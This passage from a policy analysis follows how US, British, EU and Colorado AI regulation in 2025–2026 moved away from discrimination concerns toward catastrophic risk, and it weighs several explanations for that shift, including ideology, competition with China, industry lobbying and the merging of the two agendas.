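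Nobody can enforce the accord in court, though Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". It creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), and the signatories say only that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law later. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In November, AP reported that the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies.

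The audits are also weak because the auditor judges whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. An auditor could therefore approve controls that work as designed but are too weak. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the signatories set no common testing method and that the government does not appoint the auditor. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to develop shared standards, which might solve the problem. But competitors who agree at such meetings on how to develop their products may break antitrust law. According to Crowell & Moring, plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to slow development.

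Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord a significant positive step that should give people more confidence in the technology. Arnold & Porter pointed out that voluntary commitments can over time shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed. If a company without an outside auditor later caused serious damage, its victims could cite the accord as evidence of what a careful developer does. People harmed by AI in other ways could also cite it, but only if they can show that the harm came from a failure the accord describes.

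### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October and chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. The other leaders are Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, senior Department of War official Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They were to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

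The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, this began a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle the technology. Others count the 120 days from Trump's announcement, but either way the Force's report is not due until February 2027. It had not reported by late November.

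At the same meeting, its leaders agreed to commission a separate report on AI's risks from the president's science advisers. It has three subjects:

- cybersecurity and critical infrastructure
- biosecurity and dual-use applications
- "model control and accountability"

These are close to the three tests for a dangerous model in Biden's order, which Trump had revoked 21 months earlier.

The leaders did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, according to a White House account reported by Bloomberg and cited by Stan. But they were already telling companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". Michael is to build a system for AI developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Two days later, Clayton told an interviewer that people wanted to know "the government is the cop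 on the beat". He used Anthropic's visa applications to explain why the Force was considering mandatory reporting, and rejected the idea that a company could escape responsibility because its system acted autonomously.

If the Force recommends mandatory reporting, the administration would return to one of the tools it gave up in January 2025, though for a different purpose. Biden's rule covered test results, which can reveal a dangerous ability before anyone uses it. Clayton has been talking about incidents, which companies can report only after something has gone wrong. That is good enough for a minor intrusion, because the company can repair the damage and officials can warn others, but it would be too late for a biological attack.

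Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the NSA, gave the Force qualified support in his article for the Council on Foreign Relations. He expects Clayton to let the companies form a self-regulatory organisation, like the one that supervises American stockbrokers and that Clayton oversaw when he ran the Securities and Exchange Commission. Nguyen thinks this could work if outsiders help to decide what "safety" means. Left alone, he predicts, the companies would measure only three things:

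- whether AI can develop itself
- how capable it is in cyber, biological and chemical work
- how controllable it is

Nguyen wants civil society groups to nominate an organisation that would tell the companies about other harms, such as those to child safety and violations of privacy by AI agents. Ethics and safety researchers had disagreed in 2023 about which harms to focus on, and Harris responded by putting both groups' concerns under one heading. Nguyen's proposal would not oblige the companies to act on what the organisation told them, but he suggests that groups whose demands fail should be able to complain publicly or appeal to a government overseer.

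The Justice Department set up its own task force on 5 November. It is meant to protect AI from foreign states, international criminal organisations and people or companies engaged in fraud, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The task force deals with misuse by people, so Clayton is still mainly responsible for agents that break into systems on their own.

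### A third name for the US institute

By early November the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The change followed from the September order, and NIST posted a notice that it was updating its language more generally. This was the institute's third name in three years. The second had dropped the word "safety", and the third did not restore it, although the White House was asking companies at the time to audit their controls against cyber, biological and chemical threats.

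The September order does not mention the renamed centre or give it new duties. The June order, which did not mention the centre either, let the NSA decide which models are above the threshold. The departments that designed the scheme only had to consult the Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST's director. None of the Force's four leaders comes from the Commerce Department. So catastrophic risk returned to US policy mostly outside the institute that Biden had created to study it. One argument for this is that the NSA knows more about hacking than NIST does. But the NSA works in secret, whereas NIST normally publishes its methods, and the centre's own reports had already stopped appearing.

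### The 2026 texts beside Biden's list of dangers

Biden named the dangers of irresponsible AI in one sentence of section 1 of his 2023 order. The table shows whether each one also appears in the June order, the accord and the subjects of the risk report that the Force commissioned. It leaves out the September order on terminology because that order names no danger.

| Danger in section 1 of Biden's order | June order | Accord | Force's risk report |
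|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Only with illegal access to computers | No | No |
| Discrimination and bias | No | No | No |
| Disinformation | No | No | No |
| Harm to workers | No | No | No |
| Weaker competition | No | No | No |
| Risks to national security | Cyberattacks | Cyber, biological and chemical threats | Cyberattacks and biosecurity |

The accord and the risk report also cover control over models, which Biden included in his definition of dangerous models but not in his sentence.

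A "no" in the table is weaker evidence in some columns than in others. A one-page accord on frontier models cannot cover everything, and nobody would expect an order on cybersecurity to discuss hiring software. The phrase "areas like" in the accord leaves its list open, and the signatories also want their technology to behave "as intended". A company could read that as a reason to correct a chatbot that gives women worse career advice, but the accord gives it no reason to look for the problem. The budget office's 2025 memo still requires agencies to reduce unlawful discrimination in their own use of AI, so the subject has not vanished from federal policy.

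Elsewhere the administration continued to treat rules against discrimination as a problem. The June fact sheet lists Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws as one of his achievements. In that order, he criticised Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination.

The Force could still widen its scope before February, since it has to consult consumers and public interest groups. Trump named religious organisations among those it should consult, but not trade unions or civil rights groups, which would have to take part as "public interest groups".

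## Explanations for the reversal

By late 2026, Trump administration officials were again addressing catastrophic risk, but not discrimination. People have proposed at least five explanations for the 2025 reversal, and each leads to a different prediction about other governments.

| Proposed cause | What one should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| The presidency changed party, and a new president can end an executive order alone | The framing survives where the same party stays in power or a statute protects it |
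| Republicans had come to see "safety" and "bias" as code for censorship | Republicans cut work on bias and misinformation but keep tests for weapons, while other parties keep both |
| Governments feared losing to China, and companies pressed them to loosen rules | Governments of the left and the right both retreat, first from the rules that cost business most |
| Joining bias to catastrophic risk dragged both into a fight over diversity | Policies on catastrophic risk do better where they stand alone |
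| Governments had joined the two causes only in words | Names and mission statements change, and the work goes on as before |

Several of these can be true at once, so the most useful cases are those where two of them predict opposite things.

### What Trump and his party had promised

Within weeks of Biden signing the order, Trump promised to cancel it. At a rally in Iowa in December 2023, he said he would do so on his first day back in office and would also "ban the use of AI to censor the speech of American citizens" (The Washington Times, 2024). In its platform the following July, the Republican Party promised to repeal the "dangerous" order, which it said hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI (Fortune, 2024). The party instead wanted AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing", and Trump used the phrase "human flourishing" again in his order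 of January 2025.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, emphasised Biden's method. In *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*, he calls the pledge an "unsurprising backlash" and says the White House should not have tried to make AI laws "by executive decree". This explains why Trump revoked the order within hours of taking office, but not why his administration later rebuilt only some parts of the policy, since he could have reissued any instruction under his own name.

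Republicans were divided over the policy. Republican senators Marsha Blackburn and Todd Young joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in sponsoring a bill to establish the US institute in law. The Senate Commerce Committee passed it in the summer of 2024, according to *Commerce Committee Passes Blackburn, Cantwell, Young Bipartisan Bill* (2024), a release from Blackburn's office. It never became law. If it had, Lutnick would have had much less freedom to rewrite the institute's tasks.

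### Cruz, Sacks and the charge of censorship

Ted Cruz, then the committee's senior Republican, opposed the bill. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI* reproduces his opening statement, in which he argued as follows:

1. Wealthy AI entrepreneurs exaggerate the dangers of their own products, though the existential ones are "all theoretical".
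2. Their companies place former employees in government, where they write the rules.
3. The companies then applaud a new bureaucracy, which protects them from smaller competitors.
4. Innovation moves to China.

He mockingly listed what the bureaucracy was supposed to prevent: disinformation, bias, climate change and "the entire annihilation of the human race". The list roughly matched Harris's full spectrum. But he accepted that the government could guard against some AI risks now, and named cybersecurity and his own bill against faked intimate images, which deals with one of Harris's four examples.

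Cruz also won an amendment that targeted only the ethics half of full-spectrum AI risk. According to Transformer, it directed the president to bar agencies from saying that AI should be "designed in an equitable way" or that developers should assess their products' effects on different groups. In the same debate, he attacked NIST for including "historical, societal and systemic biases" among the risks of generative AI and called the body in the bill a "radical AI Safety Institute", as MeriTalk reported.

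By 2025 Senator Ted Cruz was treating AI safety work as speech control. That April he wrote to the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that had joined the US AI Safety Institute's consortium. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*, he says the real aim of the consortium's work on fairness was a framework for "policing speech". A later report from Cruz compared NIST to the federal cybersecurity agency, which Republicans accuse of pressing social media companies to remove posts about elections, a charge the agency's officials deny. According to MeriTalk, Cruz objected to a NIST programme that tested AI products for hateful and offensive output, among other risks, and called it the start of a "censorship apparatus for AI".

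A developer may respond to a test that records hateful output by training its model to refuse more requests, and people can reasonably disagree about where refusal should begin. Cruz's suspicion about such tests therefore had some basis, although the tests themselves censor nobody. It has no bearing on tests of whether a model can help make a pathogen.

Other conservatives made less effort to separate AI safety from left-wing social policy. A column in The Blaze urged Trump to ban the "equity, climate, 'algorithmic justice,' and 'AI safety' goals" that came with Biden's order. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) describes a belief among some Republicans that "AI safety" is often a euphemism for left-wing social policy. Kraus thinks this belief could make officials suspicious of any discussion of AI risk, even one that only touches on a disputed subject.

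David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, distinguished the two halves of full-spectrum risk when he discussed two state laws on a podcast in 2025, MeriTalk reported. California's new law required large developers to disclose their safety measures and the greatest risks of their models. Sacks said it wasn't bad by itself, and objected mainly to the prospect of 50 states each writing their own version. He saw Colorado's law, which required companies to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as "woke AI". He thought a developer could comply only by adding a "DEI layer" that suppressed any output with a disparate impact, meaning worse results for a protected group.

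Sacks was thinking of chatbots, but Colorado's lawmakers had aimed at companies that used AI to decide on loans, jobs and insurance. A lender can check its own software without changing what a chatbot tells the public. Still, his different treatment of the two laws matches what Trump's officials did in 2025, when they deleted references to misinformation, diversity and fairness but kept the tests for weapons and cyberattacks. Of the five explanations, the association with censorship best accounts for the wording of the American documents.

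### China, DeepSeek and the companies

Kraus argues that Trump cannot be the whole cause, because democracies with quite different governments shifted their focus from AI's risks to its opportunities at about the same time. Kraus cites other pressures, including the race with China, lobbying, and growing evidence that AI was profitable. DeepSeek's R1 model caused record losses in Nvidia's shares in January 2025, and an influential Trump donor called the model "AI's Sputnik moment".

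DeepSeek came too late to explain Trump's pledge, which he had made more than a year earlier. It may have affected what followed, such as the Action Plan's language about a race. A year later, Sacks was still warning that pessimism about AI could cost the United States its lead, as Fortune (2026) reported.

The evidence about companies' role is mixed. Transformer reported that OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft all endorsed the 2024 bill to make the US institute permanent, so they were not trying to get rid of it. They also gained little when the institute lost its tasks on bias, since it had never published a bias test that could embarrass them. Industry had more to gain from weaker rules on access to its models, and its influence on those rules is easier to see. Kahn (2026) reported on 22 May, in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, that Trump had retreated under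 the billionaires' pressure although much of his own movement favoured regulation. Less than two weeks later, Trump signed the voluntary testing order in a milder form than an earlier draft.

Lobbying can also work against the catastrophic-risk half of the framing. France had proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models, but about 18 months later, in late 2023, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for them. In between, the French company Mistral had raised €105 million to build such models. Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder and former digital minister, warned that compliance costs "could kill Mistral". This dispute took place before Trump returned to office and was not about diversity.

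### How much there was to drop

People with opposite aims have said that little really changed. Ian Hogarth, the British institute's chair, tried to reassure the public that it had focused on security from the start. In *Initiative #7* (2025), MRC Free Speech America, a conservative group that lists Biden's AI order among 57 "censorship initiatives", complains that Trump "simply rebranded" the US institute when he should have dismantled it.

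The claim that little changed is largely right about the tests on models, which had hardly covered discrimination before the renaming. It is wrong about the rules on the government's own AI, because the budget office no longer requires agencies to tell people when an AI-enabled decision has harmed them.

### Britain under a Labour government

Explanations that blame the Republican Party fit Britain least well. Labour, a centre-left party, took over from the Conservatives in 2024, and seven months later Peter Kyle announced that the institute would not focus on bias. Labour had not campaigned against "woke AI", although Kyle did deny that the institute dealt with freedom of speech, a denial that fit the American debate better than the British one.

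Meyer saw the change as part of a strategy of "falling into lockstep" with Trump. Kyle himself talked about economic growth. Kraus notes that the government kept delaying its AI bill but published a plan for AI opportunities. Both motives probably played a part, and they are hard to separate because a government that wants American investment has an economic reason to please an American president. Correspondence between London and Washington from early 2025 might show which mattered more.

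However, the institute had stopped mentioning discrimination in descriptions of its testing by May 2024, when Sunak was still prime minister and Trump was only a candidate, so neither Labour nor Trump can have caused that first step.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, put both halves of "full-spectrum" risk into one statute. It sets duties for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit, where discrimination is a main concern, and separate duties for developers of general-purpose models. In 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk duties but began enforcing the rules on general-purpose models on schedule.

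The EU delayed the half of the AI Act that falls mainly on its own banks, employers and software suppliers. It had no change of president and no strong campaign against diversity policies in AI that could explain the delay. Kraus reports that the Trump administration lobbied against putting the Act into effect, but if that pressure had decided the matter, one would expect the EU to have delayed the rules on general-purpose models first, because American companies make most of the best ones.

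Cost to domestic business therefore explains the European pattern better than ideology does. Calls for delay had been growing since 2025, when Sweden's prime minister asked for a pause in the rollout and the European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability. The European case also supports Thierer's point about executive decrees. Trump ended Biden's order with one line in a list, whereas the EU had to amend a law and has so far only delayed part of it.

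### Colorado's discrimination law

Colorado tried to legislate what Biden had mostly left to guidance. Its 2024 law, which never took effect, would have required companies that used AI for important decisions to assess their systems every year and take reasonable care to avoid discrimination.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signs the law but expresses "reservations" |
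| August 2025 | Legislators fail to agree on changes and move the start from February to June 2026 |
| March 2026 | A working group that Polis convened proposes a narrower framework |
| 9 April 2026 | Elon Musk's company xAI sues to block the law |
| 24 April 2026 | The US Justice Department joins the case on xAI's side |
| 27 April 2026 | A magistrate judge approves a pause in enforcement that xAI and the state had agreed |
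| 14 May 2026 | Polis signs a replacement, which applies from 1 January 2027 |

Tech Times' *Colorado's AI Anti-Discrimination Law Is Dead Before It Ever Took Effect* (2026) attributes the collapse to xAI's lawsuit, the Justice Department's intervention and the replacement bill. The retreat had started before the lawsuit, though the lawsuit certainly added urgency. According to KUNC's *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* (2026), five leading Colorado Democrats, including Senator Michael Bennet and the attorney general, successfully pressed for a delay in 2025. Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux* adds that the replacement reflects the working group's recommendations, which came out before xAI sued. The legislature passed the replacement by 57 votes to 6 and 34 to 1. Democrats thus largely abandoned the strongest state law on algorithmic discrimination without any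 change in party control of the state.

The Justice Department's objection to Colorado's AI law was about diversity. In Colorado Politics' *Colorado’s unprecedented AI law can’t be enforced yet, judge rules* (2026), Assistant Attorney General Harmeet Dhillon says it is illegal to make companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology". Her department's one specific point was that the law exempted algorithms designed to increase diversity or "redress historic discrimination". A ban on unequal treatment that permits some of it needs a justification, but removing the exemption would have met the department's point and kept the ban.

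Colorado's new law still gives people some protections. According to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026), companies must give notice before they use a covered system to influence an important decision. Within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, they must describe it and explain the software's part in it. People can then correct wrong data and ask for a review by a person who can overrule the software, as far as that is "commercially reasonable". A tenant rejected by a landlord's software, for example, would learn that software was involved.

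Whether Colorado can enforce the new law depends on the court. The state's Department of Law adopted final rules in late November 2026. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), xAI then has 28 days to ask for an injunction, and the attorney general may not enforce the law until 14 days after a ruling on such a request. The Trump administration has continued to use the old law as an example. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that a federal proposal named it in July, two months after its repeal.

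### State laws on frontier models

California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier-model laws, which deal mainly with catastrophic risk. Sacks found California's law tolerable on its own. The contrast with Colorado's discrimination law resembles the European one. A discrimination law affects every company that uses software to choose tenants or employees, so it draws more opponents than a frontier-model law, which affects only a handful of developers.

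State rules on present harms have not disappeared, though. *Navigating the California and Colorado ADMT rules* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) reports that California's privacy regulator has finalised rules on automated decisions that also start on 1 January 2027. The rules apply only to businesses covered by the state's privacy act.

Republicans have also defended state AI laws. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on them from Trump's budget bill. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes the opposition to the ban as an alliance of left-wing Democrats, union leaders, religious conservatives and populists such as Steve Bannon. A Republican legislator named Paxton objected because the ban would have undone a new state law to protect children. The administration had wanted the ban to pass. Sacks said it failed because Republicans didn't want to be seen siding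 with large technology companies that, in his view, had censored conservatives during the pandemic.

### Whether bias dragged catastrophic risk down

Before the reversal, some people warned against treating extinction risk and fairness as one cause. In March 2024, ten months before Trump revoked the order, *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024) quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wanted "different names" for preventing extinction and making bank loans fair because he saw them as different problems. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute also preferred precise terms. A participant in a White House advisory committee's discussion worried that conservatives would come to equate AI safety with "woke AI". Albergotti compared the broad definition to making the federal workplace safety regulator also responsible for discrimination, retraining and carbon emissions.

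The best argument for this view is that the prediction came true. Republicans who disliked equity policies attacked the institute, partly because of them. The duty to report dangerous models, which was unrelated to diversity, ended the same day as the civil rights instructions because Biden had put both in one document. California's law, which left out discrimination, drew a much milder response from Sacks than Colorado's did.

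*Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* gives some support to this explanation, but Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, notes that Sacks has repeatedly attacked safety advocates even though they are perhaps the "least left-aligned, most pro-technology" of the tech right's opponents. In November 2025, Sacks blamed public hostility to AI on a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex", according to *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025). He was objecting to the warnings of catastrophe themselves, as Cruz had in his opening statement in 2024.

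The strongest evidence against the warning is that the June 2026 order still required nothing of developers, even though officials had by then removed discrimination from the subject entirely. If diversity had been the main obstacle to binding rules on dangerous models, removing it should have made those rules easier to adopt. Including bias probably led to the US institute's renaming and lost it some Republican goodwill. It is much less likely to explain the end of the reporting duty, which an administration hostile to regulation would have ended anyway.

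Alondra Nelson, who led the work on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, rejected the premise. She told Albergotti that AI safety had "always included a broad definition", and that the British had tried to narrow it. She also said its wider subjects, such as young people's mental health and fraud against older people, had some bipartisan support. The alliance against the ban on state laws supports her claim on child protection, but it is weaker evidence of agreement on discrimination, where the parties differ most.

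Three kinds of evidence would help to settle the question:

- Records of the review that Trump ordered in January 2025. If officials wanted to keep the reporting duty and gave it up because it came from a "woke" order, the critics of joining are right.
- Votes by the same Republicans on a testing bill with and without language on equity. Cruz's amendment came close to this, but the committee did not vote on both versions of the bill as a whole.
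- An experiment that describes the institute to Republican voters or legislative staff in two ways, as testing for weapons only or for weapons and bias.

A large drop in support when bias is added would show that Yudkowsky and Aguirre were right, while no change would mean that Nelson's broad definition did little harm.

### What each side concluded

Ethics researchers and campaigners mostly treated the reversal as a loss of protection. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute asked who would now look for bias. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, made a similar complaint about Democrats, calling it unfortunate that Colorado had again delayed protection from "real and documented harms". An essay in Tech Policy Press goes further, arguing that people who care about present harms should resist the broad safety label altogether, because activists might end up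 checking audits and test results while companies continued to extract data and exploit workers. On this view, the label served the ethics side poorly even while governments supported it.

Safety advocates were calmer in 2025. Eric Gastfriend of Americans for Responsible Innovation called Trump's January order a "placeholder", according to Fortune (2025), and waited for a full strategy. Since then, advocates have disagreed about whom to work with. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that safety organisations should take no position on any other issue. It gives the example of an astronomer who finds an asteroid on course for Earth and then spends her spare time posting about zoning reform, which would make people start to doubt the asteroid. The essay suggests that climate campaigners lost Republicans partly in this way.

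A commenter on the essay replied that the left already wanted to restrain AI companies, and that avoiding the left had led safety-minded people to join those companies. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues for working together on practical grounds, because worries about jobs, cyberattacks and surveillance may be what gets existential risk onto the agenda. In the article, Alex McCoy, who organises on the left for an advocacy group, calls these "the things that people are feeling right now". He hopes they can lead people to take catastrophic risk seriously. Harris tried the reverse in London, where she wanted fear of catastrophe to make people take present harms seriously.

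### Polls by party

Voters divide less over AI safety than politicians do. Rob Wiblin hosts the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that treats AI as a leading risk. In a review of the politics after the November 2026 midterm elections, he reports that four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if this slows development. He also says 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly.

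Wiblin favours much stricter rules, and he summarises the results without quoting the questions. The wording matters because a question about "AI safety rules" leaves respondents to decide what the rules are for. One Republican may think of children and chatbots, another of hackers, and few are likely to think of unfair loan decisions unprompted. A poll worded like this can show that Republican voters don't share Cruz's suspicion of the word "safety", but not whether they would support the half of the framing that their party removed.

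The high support is more convincing because the question mentioned slower development instead of simply asking whether safety is good. But respondents give up nothing by accepting slower development in a survey. Wiblin does not expect the polls to decide much in Congress. Trump can veto a bill, and an override needs 67 votes in the Senate, where Democrats will have 56, so at least 11 Republican senators would have to vote to override.
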